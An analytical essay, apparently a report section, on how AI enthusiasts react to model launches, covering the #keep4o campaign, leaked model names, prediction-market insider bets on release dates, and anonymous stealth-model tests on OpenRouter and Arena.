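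### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, but restored it within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, typically for work. About 6% did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories.

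The people who relied on GPT-4o had often put a lot of effort into learning its quirks. One had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Others were grieving. Some had given their GPT-4o a name and didn't believe the same character could exist on another model, which may be why few of them talked about moving to a competitor.

Lai also looked at when people moved from describing a personal loss to talking about their rights as users. Among posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made demands about rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts used such language, and part of this link is just wording, because someone who complains of being forced is already close to arguing about choice. Still, the complaint was common well beyond these posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found it on Reddit,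 and *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes Japanese and English comments asking for the old model back as an option.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, by which time OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret:

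| Main theme of the post | Share |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organizing the campaign | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| The distinctive value of GPT-4o | 9.5% |
| Changes to the model's settings, safeguards or behaviour | 7.9% |
| OpenAI's handling of the removal and replacement | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
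| No clear theme | 22.8% |

Users made specific demands in just under half of these posts, sometimes several in one post. In 46% of the posts with demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, and in 42% they asked for access to GPT-4o. They wanted more control over which model they used in about 20%, and proper notice or an adequate replacement in 12%.

These percentages are rough because Wu hasn't yet published checks on the coding of demands and themes. The only published checks compare how five AI models and one person coded 200 posts for people's reasons for wanting to keep the model.

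The campaigners were also few and persistent. The average account in Wu's collection posted about ten times, and the average account in Lai's about four. Anyone who was glad to see GPT-4o go had no reason to use the hashtag. But the two studies agree on what this very vocal group of users wanted. Most of its demands would have made OpenAI slower to replace its models, and it was not asking for faster releases.

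### Delays and safeguards

Nobody appears to have published a study of how enthusiasts react to a delayed release, so the belief that fans punish labs for waiting depends on anecdotes. Rahimzadeh and colleagues centred every comparison on a model's release date, so a launch that slipped by two months looks the same in their data as one that was on time. A researcher could study delays without much difficulty by comparing posts from before and after labs announced postponements, ideally alongside posts from forums for a rival that hadn't postponed anything.

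No research on safeguards isolates a particular one and measures how opinion on enthusiast forums changed when a lab introduced it. Wu's study comes closest. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. About 21% of the #keep4o posts with demands opposed this or some other intervention in the model's behaviour. That category mixes safety measures with ordinary changes to settings, so the share that objected to safety measures as such can be no larger. In 39% of these posts, people argued that the replacement was inadequate. Only 15% appealed to users' rights.

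Posts about companion apps show similar resentment. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found that users were often dissatisfied after they perceived tighter limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play. Users who noticed shorter or shallower replies tended to blame a model update or censorship but had little way to tell which was responsible, so a company can be blamed for restrictions it didn't impose.

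People may support the aim of a safeguard but object to how it is applied. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which covers teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to abrupt, total restrictions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and answers to test how much the form of a refusal matters. When the model gave general information but left out details that someone could act on, negative perceptions were less than half as common as after a flat refusal. The user's actual motive for asking made almost no difference. If enthusiasts react the same way, a lab could quiet many complaints about refusals by changing how its model declines, without removing the safeguard. However, the experiment did not study a launch, and people who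 are part of a campaign may be harder to placate.

People may also resent a safety improvement without recognizing it as one. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the #keep4o complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost their empathy. They put GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies out of 10. Average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83. Scores for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In the early turns of one conversation, in which a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on crisis recognition, while GPT-5-mini never dropped below 7.8. The newer models were worse at avoiding advice best left to professionals, with scores falling from 9.70 to 9.28.

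Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They never asked users what had changed for them, they relied on their own company's scoring system, and they tested GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o. A judge that gives nearly every conversation about 9 for empathy may also be unable to detect the warmth that people missed. If their conclusion is right, the campaign was partly punishing OpenAI for a model that is better at noticing when someone is in danger.

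### What counting posts can't settle

A change in mood around a release date may have nothing to do with the release. Claude 4.5 came out 55 days after Claude 4.1, so the same 2,695 posts serve as the "after" period for Claude 4.1 and the "before" period for Claude 4.5. Those posts date from the weeks of the bug and the new usage limits. Claude 4.5 would have looked like an improvement even if it was no better than Claude 4.1, because Anthropic had fixed the bug by then. Similarly, the 104 days after Google's Gemini 2.5 included a replacement version of the model, a developer conference and a change to what people could use for free.

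The significance tests also treat every post as independent. But the same people post repeatedly and react to one another, so the tests make the results look more certain than they are.

AI may have written some of the posts, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues had no reliable way to identify which. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) covers machine-generated text in 51 large subreddits between 2022 and 2024. The researchers found little overall, but up to 9% in some communities in some months. They counted only longer texts that their detector was nearly certain about, so they probably missed a lot, and their data end before GPT-5. A few percent of AI-written posts wouldn't explain a ten-point swing unless those posts were heavily one-sided and appeared suddenly at the launch.

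The forums attract early adopters and also overrepresent some labs' users. In February 2026, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 6% used Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Gemini had four times as many American users as Claude, yet the Google forums in the Reddit study produced only 1.4 times as many posts as the Anthropic ones. The study doesn't cover Microsoft's Copilot, which 17% of adults used. Posts about Anthropic's models were negative more often in the forums devoted to Claude (37%) than elsewhere (29%), so product forums don't always favor their own products.

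The most serious gap is the lack of evidence on how labs respond. Rahimzadeh and colleagues advise labs to advertise only what people can already use, keep old models available during a transition and prepare for a rush of demand, but they didn't study whether any lab reads the forums or acts on them. Labs also have their own figures, which can differ from the reaction on forums. Wu cites estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue jumped by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and that May 2024 was the app's best month up to then, at $20.3 million. On Reddit, the same launch produced the biggest surge of complaints about undelivered features in three years of posts.

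## Teasers, leaked names and bets on release dates

The expectation gap around GPT-4o began with OpenAI's demonstration, but enthusiasts often form expectations before a lab has announced anything. They work from model names in software, stray web pages, hints from staff and, more recently, betting odds on launch dates. Most of these clues carry a date, so anyone can later compare them with what the lab did.

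### Where the clues come from

Before a launch, a lab has to load the new model onto the servers of the cloud companies that will sell it, add its name to apps and documentation, and give it to outside testers. Each step puts the name in front of more people or onto more machines. People who run leak accounts, such as Tibor Blaho, look for it in the code of released products. Others search cloud catalogues, partner companies' settings pages and search engine caches.

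In early February 2026, people on X shared a screenshot of an error log from Vertex AI, a Google service that rents models, including Anthropic's, to businesses. The log contained the name "claude-sonnet-5@20260203", but Anthropic had no such model on sale. According to Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026), a developer named Ben Taleb Jr. then ran a script that requested several models by name from Google's servers. The fake name "claude-sonnet-99" returned error 404, the standard web code for something that doesn't exist. Both "claude-sonnet-5" and "claude-opus-4.6" returned 403, the code for something the user isn't allowed to access.

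The fake name makes this a decent test, because without it the 403 might have been the servers' response to any name they didn't recognize. But the test only shows that Google's system had some record of the two names. It doesn't show whether each name referred to a finished model, an early version or nothing yet, or when a model would launch.

People inferred a release date from the digits at the end of the leaked model name. *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch* (Çıtak, 2026) reported on 4 February that the model, supposedly codenamed "Fennec", might launch on 3 February. There was reason to doubt this inference, because the name of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model ends in 20251101, but the model came out late in November 2025. The digits evidently record some step before release.

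Other details followed within 48 hours. One rumour was that the model had scored 82.1% on SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, which would have beaten Opus 4.5. Another was that it would be 50% cheaper than Opus 4.5, but the prices quoted for the two models, about $7.50 and $75 per million output tokens, differed by a factor of ten. TestingCatalog claimed to have tried a version that could take in 128,000 tokens at once, while leaked specifications listed a million. Anthropic did not comment.

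Opus 4.6 came out that month, but Sonnet 5 did not. Anthropic's next Sonnet model was Sonnet 4.6, and months later TheWinCentral was still asking whether the leaked name had been an internal placeholder. Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June (Willison, 2026, *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*).

The same test on the same servers gave one good prediction and one bad one. Anthropic may have renamed the February model, reserved a name it didn't need yet, or built a Sonnet 5 and held it back. Only the last would be a delay, and outsiders can't tell which happened. A leak can make people believe in a delay that never happened, and a lab could take as much abuse for an imagined delay as for a real one.

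Even text from a lab's own website can mislead. In March 2024, a search for an announcement of "gpt-4.5 turbo" returned a dead link on OpenAI's blog (Willison, 2024, *The Bing Cache thinks GPT-4.5 is coming*). The search engine still showed a snippet of the missing page, which gave the model's capacity and a training data cutoff of June 2024. Willison wondered whether this meant a June launch, but doubted it because OpenAI usually spent a long time red-teaming models (having people attack them to find weaknesses) after training. OpenAI's next big release was GPT-4o, in May.

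### The Strawberry account

Staff hints are harder to check than server errors because they usually contain no claim. The best-known example began on 7 August 2024, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a picture of strawberries growing in planters with the caption "i love summer in the garden". Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some of its staff thought could be a breakthrough, and in July 2024 that the company was working on reasoning under the codename Strawberry.

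VentureBeat described Altman's followers as giddy with excitement. The aggregator account Chubby asked, "What other clues do we need?" Some connected the photo with a codenamed chatbot that had just appeared on a public testing site. The preannouncement carried very little risk for Altman, since he had named no product or date and could deny that the photo was a hint.

Hours later, an anonymous account with strawberry emojis for a name posted about reaching "level 2". According to Marketing AI Institute, this referred to a five-level scale on which OpenAI tracked its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Level 2 was the next step beyond the models of the day. The account looked amateurish, used a picture from the film *Her* and often posted lines like "you're about to taste agi". Then Altman replied to it, apparently unprompted. Intelligencer's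 *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad* argues that this one reply made an absurd story plausible to receptive enthusiasts.

The account later predicted release dates. The blog I Like Kill Nerds (2024) recorded the account's claim that GPT-5 would arrive the next day, and observed that many people would unfollow and block the account if it didn't. GPT-5 arrived a year later. Other predicted dates also passed, and r/singularity banned mention of the account. Its hints at being an OpenAI insider turned out to be "totally untrue", according to Business Insider's *The Sam Altman stans are having a meltdown. This sounds familiar* (2024).

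Some people had become very invested by then. Marie Haynes, a commentator on search engines and AI, wrote a long post about how the account had duped her. When OpenAI published a paper on 15 August about telling real people from AI personas online, Haynes felt that "suddenly everything made sense" and connected the paper with the strawberry posts. Around the same time, listeners to live audio discussions on X began to suspect that a speaker called Lily Ashwood was an unreleased OpenAI model. They questioned her as if she were a chatbot and analysed her background noise. Ashwood, who described herself as a single mother from Massachusetts, released a video making fun of the suspicion, which some listeners took as more evidence that she was an AI.

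This may have been a marketing success, but a garden photo and one reply are thin evidence of a strategy, and Altman may simply have found it funny. Intelligencer does argue that cryptic staff posts and secrecy about products had built anticipation that materially benefited OpenAI, partly because its increasingly sceptical investors wanted to hear that bigger models were coming. The timing also fits the theory that labs tease when customers are most likely to leave. Nearly 17 months had passed since GPT-4, and VentureBeat noted that Anthropic, Google and Meta now had models that equalled or beat OpenAI's on some tasks.

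In Levy's model of vaporware, the firm that makes a false promise is penalized for it. When these dates failed, the community penalized the anonymous account rather than OpenAI, which had promised nothing. If a lab can get the excitement of a launch date from an outsider's guess and a friendly reply from its chief executive, watchful fans do less to keep it honest than the model implies.

A sourced press report from the same period was much more accurate about the release date than the account that Altman answered. Windows Central, citing The Information, reported that Strawberry would arrive within two weeks and would at first handle only text. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September.

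### Altman asks fans to expect less

On 20 January 2025, five months after the strawberry teaser, Altman wrote on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He said OpenAI would not release AGI the next month and had not built it. Some "cool stuff" was coming, but people should cut their expectations by "100x".

*Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) traces the rumours partly to OpenAI's own employees, whose teasers about the company's reasoning models had convinced some fans that it had already reached AGI. OpenAI had said in December that it was testing a new reasoning model, o3. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then offered a theory of why OpenAI's staff seemed "almost euphorically" optimistic on Twitter. He argued that reasoning models could produce training data for their successors, and that the company might have reached the point where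 its models could begin to automate AI research. Altman had just written on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

Three days before Altman's post, Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, had complained about "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved. OpenAI staff were thus both encouraging and discouraging rumours in the same month, which looks more like individuals posting on X on their own initiative than a coordinated campaign.

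Altman had an obvious reason to step in. Anything OpenAI launched in the following weeks would look weak next to AGI, and the company would be blamed for a disappointment it had only partly caused. He may also have worried about how the rumours sounded to regulators or business customers. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment, so Altman's motive is a guess.

Whatever the motive, the episode is good evidence that the head of a lab follows this audience's mood and cares enough to try to change it. But he responded only with a post, and there is no sign that he changed what OpenAI would release or when. The rumours also count against the idea that fans stop believing hints after earlier ones prove false. The community had seen the strawberry dates prove wrong in August, yet by January it was ready to believe something much bigger. Some of these fans may have been new,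 and nobody has checked how many of the people fooled in August were fooled again.

### The draft announcement of Claude Mythos

On 26 March 2026, the public learned of an unreleased Anthropic model from the company's own website. The content management system behind Anthropic's blog made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve unpublished files from the system without logging in.

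There were close to 3,000 such files. Most seemed to be unused banners and logos, but one was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the material. After Fortune told Anthropic about it, the company closed the store and blamed "human error".

According to the draft described in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Anthropic had finished training Mythos and called it by far its most powerful model. Mythos belonged to a new tier, Capybara, above the Opus models that had been the company's largest. It was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that a wave of models would follow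 that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic therefore planned to release it first to a small group of organizations, to give them a head start on securing their code.

After the leak, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the company was testing a general-purpose model with a few early customers, called it "a step change" and said Anthropic was "being deliberate about how we release it". The leak forced Anthropic to explain an unreleased model on the day the public learned of it, which is why leaks worry cautious labs.

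The explanation may not have hurt Anthropic, and the company may not have changed its plans. The confirmation was flattering and brought Anthropic a news story about its best model when customers couldn't compare the claims with the product. The draft already included the staged release, so Anthropic can't have adopted it in response to the reaction, although it could have anticipated a reaction. Anthropic did restrict access when it later announced Mythos Preview.

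The draft is also weaker evidence of Anthropic's private beliefs than an internal memo with the same warnings would have been. People tend to trust a leaked document because its writers didn't expect outsiders to read it, but Anthropic wrote this draft for the public and hadn't published it yet. Its warnings could therefore be as sincere or as promotional as those in any announcement.

Enthusiasts didn't find this leak, and it could have happened to a company with no fans. In 2018, Apple exposed the names of new iPhones in a file on its website hours before their launch. Fans have more effect on how many people look for leaks. Nolan points out that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, can now automate much of the search by scanning public files and guessing how a company names them. A hobbyist once needed patience and some skill to do this, but can now set a program to check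 thousands of addresses overnight.

### Betting on launch dates

Prediction markets let people bet on when a model will launch. On Polymarket, the best known of them, a share in an outcome pays $1 if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. If shares in a launch this week sell at that price, an employee who knows the launch will happen on Thursday can turn $1,000 into about $5,000.

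Some of these markets are large for such a narrow subject. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, shows 3,568 traders and about $6 million in trades on one question about when Google would release Gemini 3.0. According to Struct's *Google Gemini Parlay* page, trades on five different deadlines for the release of a Claude Mythos model totalled about $4 million. These totals count every purchase and sale, so the amount at risk at any moment was smaller, and some of the trading came from bots and professional gamblers. Still, people can now make money from information about a lab's schedule by betting on it, which they can't do by posting a rumour on Reddit.

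Bettors' interests differ from fans'. Someone who has bet against a June launch makes money if the lab takes another month to test. Bettors also care a great deal about how a lab releases a model. The Gemini question required access for the general public, so an open beta would count but a closed one would not. If a lab chose a cautious staged release, the people who had bet on a delay could therefore win.

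Several well-timed bets have led people to suspect that insiders placed them. The Information reported that in the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. Gizmodo described trades by an account called AlphaRaccoon, which picked the exact launch day of Gemini 3.0. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched Polymarket's records for suspicious bets on OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reproduces part of a WIRED report, gives the results of that search.

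| Event | Who bet | Amount | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023 | One new account | Won over $16,000 | Slashdot |
| ChatGPT browser, 2025 | 13 new accounts | Staked $309,486 | Slashdot |
| Gemini 3.0, November 2025 | AlphaRaccoon | Won over $150,000 | Gizmodo |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Four accounts | Won over $13,000 together | The Information |

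Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In early 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told staff in an internal message. OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades, so the public doesn't know whether the trades involved a launch date or whether any of the 77 positions belonged to the employee.

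AlphaRaccoon's case led to a prosecution in May 2026, when the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he ran the account, risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Google put him on leave (Fortune, 2026).

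The charges are about Google's "Year in Search", an annual ranking of popular searches, so they don't prove that somebody at Google cashed in on the Gemini launch. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), the government alleges that Spagnuolo looked up the confidential rankings in an internal tool and then bet on which celebrities would top them. The charges make the Gemini bet more suspicious, because it came from the same account. But its odds were much less lopsided than those of the search bets, as Gizmodo noted, so an outsider could more plausibly have won it.

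Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September 2026. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting WIRED, reports that Spagnuolo doesn't outright deny making money from internal information. His lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, not financial instruments, that the United States has no authority over an Italian in Zurich who used a non-US platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

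The last argument could matter for launch dates. A US appeals court held in 2025 that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has economic value of its own to the company. So prosecutors have stressed how much advertising and attention Google gets from revealing the rankings all at once. A lab could make a similar argument about a model launch, and add that a rival who knew the date could launch first. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

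### How analysts pick out suspicious bets

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, which shows what each account bought and when, but not who owns the account. Unusual Whales looked at each account's age, trading history and stake, among other things. A new account that bets a lot of money on one outcome, wins and never bets again looks like it belongs to someone with inside information. Matt Saincome, Unusual Whales' chief executive, puts the most weight on clustering, as with the 13 accounts that bet on the ChatGPT browser. None had a trading history, and all appeared in the 40 hours before the launch.

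Screening for new accounts with large wins also catches lucky people. Suppose 1,000 new accounts each bet on a date that has a 10% chance of being right. About 100 of them will win by luck. If 10 insiders also open accounts and win, the screen flags about 110 accounts, most of them belonging to people who knew nothing. In practice the share of insiders could be much higher, but no one can work out the share from the flagged accounts alone.

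Luck is a poor explanation for the 13 browser accounts. If each had independently picked an outcome with a 10% chance, the odds of all 13 winning would be one in ten trillion. But the bets may not have been independent. One person could have opened all 13 accounts, or 13 people could have read the same leak account or noticed the same new name on a server and reached the same conclusion. Saincome's figure also covers only new accounts that bet on the right outcome. Judging how surprising it is would require knowing how many new accounts bet on the wrong one.

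Bettors also copy each other. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by ACDC, a group that investigates corruption with public data, notes that some AI bots look for patterns of possible insider trading and alert people to bet in those markets. A single informed or lucky bet can therefore attract so many others that together they look like a conspiracy. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, one suspicious bet drew copycat bets of $200,000 and $100,000, one of them from a bot.

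The same screening method can also miss people. ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) labelled a class of suspiciously successful long-shot accounts "Orcas" and found 152 that did especially well on military questions, winning 97.2% of the time on average. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier charged over bets allegedly based on classified information, wasn't among them because he had built up his position more slowly. ACDC studied military bets, not AI launches, but an OpenAI employee could presumably avoid Unusual Whales' filters by betting slowly too.

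Some reports allege a leak before the outcome is known. On 28 November 2025, ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) treated a group of matching bets on a 16-day window as an insider leak before Google had released the model. Headlines like this can move the odds, which other enthusiasts may then cite as independent confirmation.

OpenAI's dismissal of its employee is better evidence than any of these patterns, because the company could compare the trades with what the person knew. It shows that at least one insider used confidential information in this way. The 77 positions suggest there were more but don't show how many.

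### Guessing a launch from testers' silence

Even if labs keep model names off servers and staff off Polymarket, outsiders can still look for indirect signs of a coming release. Reworr, a researcher at Palisade Research, tested one such sign and posted the results on LessWrong. OpenAI gives its red-teamers access to a new model a few weeks before launch, and Reworr reasoned that they would be busy then and might post less on Twitter.

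Reworr took the names of about 30 red-teamers from OpenAI's system cards, collected their tweets and compared their activity with the dates of known launches. Their activity dipped slightly before launches, but the signal was too weak to be reliable. There were few accounts, and Twitter's restrictions limited how far back the data went. Even a clear dip would have needed checking against periods without launches, since people also post less during holidays and conferences.

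The attempt failed, but it points to a possible drawback of openness. OpenAI named its testers in a safety document, which helps readers judge who examined the model, but an outsider用 those names to look for launch dates. A lab worried about leaks could publish fewer names or give fewer outsiders access to the model, though there's no evidence that any lab has done so for this reason. Such secrecy would be bad for everyone else, because the public would lose some assurance about safety so that the lab could keep a launch secret.

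### Whether a leak has moved a launch

People eager for early information write scripts to query Google's servers, stake millions of dollars on release deadlines and read meaning into a photo of a garden. Labs have lost some control over when they talk about a model and what they have to deny. At least two have responded in public. OpenAI asked people to lower their expectations, and Anthropic confirmed that Mythos existed.

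To show that a leak moved a launch date, someone would need to know the lab's plan before the leak and compare it with what happened afterwards. The Mythos draft came close to providing that plan. It was laid out as a finished web page with a publication date, which Nolan mentions but doesn't give. If that date was well after the actual announcement, it would be some evidence that the leak hurried Anthropic into announcing the model, though not necessarily into releasing it.

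The other cases are weak evidence for the opposite, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic acted as though missing a date predicted by outsiders would do it much harm. The Strawberry account predicted GPT-5 a year too early. After the February leak, enthusiasts and part of the trade press expected Sonnet 5 within days, but Anthropic said nothing and took nearly five months to release a model with that name. If Anthropic had only renamed the leaked model, it may have shipped that model on the schedule it had planned all along.

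These cases are famous, and people mostly remember leaks that were dramatic or embarrassingly wrong. A fairer test would be to log every leaked model name on the day it surfaced, then record what the lab shipped, under what name and how much later. The test would also have to distinguish leaks that speed up a launch from leaks that happen because a launch is near. Names reach cloud servers in the final weeks of preparation, so many leaks would come shortly before a release even if they had no effect on it.

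## Anonymous test models and public leaderboards

Labs also deliberately let enthusiasts try unreleased models, which appear anonymously under codenames. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) hosts some of these tests and asks visitors to vote on models' answers. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account, hosts others.

### From codename to reveal

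On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. An unreleased model can appear under an alias. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a model of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one.

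In OpenRouter's tests, the lab learns from how much people use the model, what they ask it to do and what they post about it, rather than from votes.

On 20 August 2026, OpenRouter listed a free coding model called Ox Alpha from an unnamed provider. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) describes the model's first few days. OpenCode, a coding tool, offered it on the same day with almost no usage limits. Ben Davis, a developer, tested Ox Alpha on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and it scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5. Davis warned that ten tasks were too few for a trustworthy result. On the full test, Ox Alpha scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a middle setting.

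People also tried to identify Ox Alpha's maker. The developer unclecode built a tool that sends nine technical probes to a model's server and compares the responses with those of known models. It checks, among other things, how the server splits text into tokens, the chunks a model processes. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), on six of the nine probes. The developer cautioned that this proved shared infrastructure but not identity. In *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, Сизов (2026) found one r/singularity post arguing that the model couldn't be Chinese and another expressing "high confidence" that it was.

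On 26 August, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was its new model GLM-5.3-Flash and put the weights online, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026).

Guesses about Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, were less accurate. According to Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, many developers suspected that it was DeepSeek's next model, V4. Its advertised size and memory matched the rumours about V4, and its training data ended in the same month as that of DeepSeek's chatbot. One engineer called its style of reasoning the strongest signal. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests, examined how it handled tokens and thought it probably wasn't V4. The model turned out to belong to the phone maker Xiaomi.

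Platforms take steps to hide who made an anonymous test model. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that OpenRouter agreed to test. Error messages and message IDs could have revealed that OpenAI made the model, and OpenRouter had one day to deal with them before a trial planned to last two weeks.

### What labs gain and users don't know

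A codename lets a lab learn what people think of a model before they know who made it. According to NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral*, a codename also protects the company's reputation if the model turns out to be flawed. The lab can quietly withdraw a disappointing model without being accused of missing a launch date. A lab that fears its model will fall short of expectations can therefore get enthusiasts' verdict early with little risk.

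Anonymous testing also gives the lab data. OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) records a notice that the provider logged every prompt and answer and might use them to improve the model. After five days, Zhipu AI identified Pony Alpha as part of its GLM-5 system. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), users get free access in return for their content, and the model's maker can ask to remain unnamed. The agreement also forbids users to publish confidential technical information about a model's performance, even though the test gets much of its publicity from people posting scores.

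Z.ai's launch page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, calls Ox Alpha the most popular model of the week and notes that all its traffic ran on Chinese AI chips. MindStudio's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, a post on a software company's blog, reports a total of 44 trillion tokens from more than 500,000 users. Because the model was free and almost unlimited, these figures are better evidence that Z.ai could serve many users than that those users preferred its model.

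Some of those people might have avoided Ox Alpha if they had known it was Zhipu AI's. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations it names, and said that the companies it was adding helped modernize China's military. Users who sent their employers' code to Ox Alpha couldn't take that into account.

Users had conflicting information about how their prompts would be handled. OpenRouter said in its *Ox Alpha* listing that the provider would keep prompts but not train on them, while OpenCode advertised that the provider would keep nothing. At the time, OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous models allowed training. The version dated 14 September allows training only for models whose listings disclose it.

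Users also couldn't be sure that they were testing the eventual product. MindStudio reports that Ox Alpha scored 70 out of 80 on a set of eight tasks, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored 63 through Z.ai's official service. Three visual tasks accounted for the whole drop, which could be due to chance, a difference in how Z.ai ran the two services, or a change to the model.

### Whether a public test is a release

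OpenRouter lists Ox Alpha's release date as 20 August, but Z.ai says it ran the Ox Alpha test "before release". By Z.ai's definition, the public can use a model for six days before its release. A lab that promises a safety report at release could therefore keep its promise and still run a large public test without one.

There may be no safety report for Ox Alpha. Z.ai's launch page covers the model's design, test scores, chips and suggested uses, but has no section on safety. A contributor noted on Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page that the technical report cited in the model card dates from February 2026 and describes the original GLM-5. That report can't contain safety tests of a model that came out in August. If Z.ai has written a system card for GLM-5.3-Flash, the launch page doesn't include it.

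Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, the larger model it launched on 14 August. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated them. GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. Enthusiasts were impatient for the weights, but that evidently didn't stop Z.ai from planning the delay.

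But Z.ai began the anonymous test of the smaller model in the middle of those two weeks. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports the larger model's cybersecurity scores but doesn't describe the safety review. The launch page for the smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, includes neither scores nor a description of the review. The smaller model has a different design and may well be less dangerous, but its users had no way to check.

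A public test can be a precaution. Z.ai could have switched off Ox Alpha if it had caused problems, but it can't take back published weights. Half a million users might also find a problem that a small team missed. However, Z.ai said the test was meant to gather user feedback, and six days left little time to fix anything serious.

A lab's legal duties when it tests a model anonymously depend on how the law defines release. California's SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, but exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A lab could argue that a codenamed test is an evaluation, though OpenRouter recommended Ox Alpha for "production workloads", which sounds like ordinary use. Under the EU's AI Act, even supplying a model for free can count as placing it on the market.

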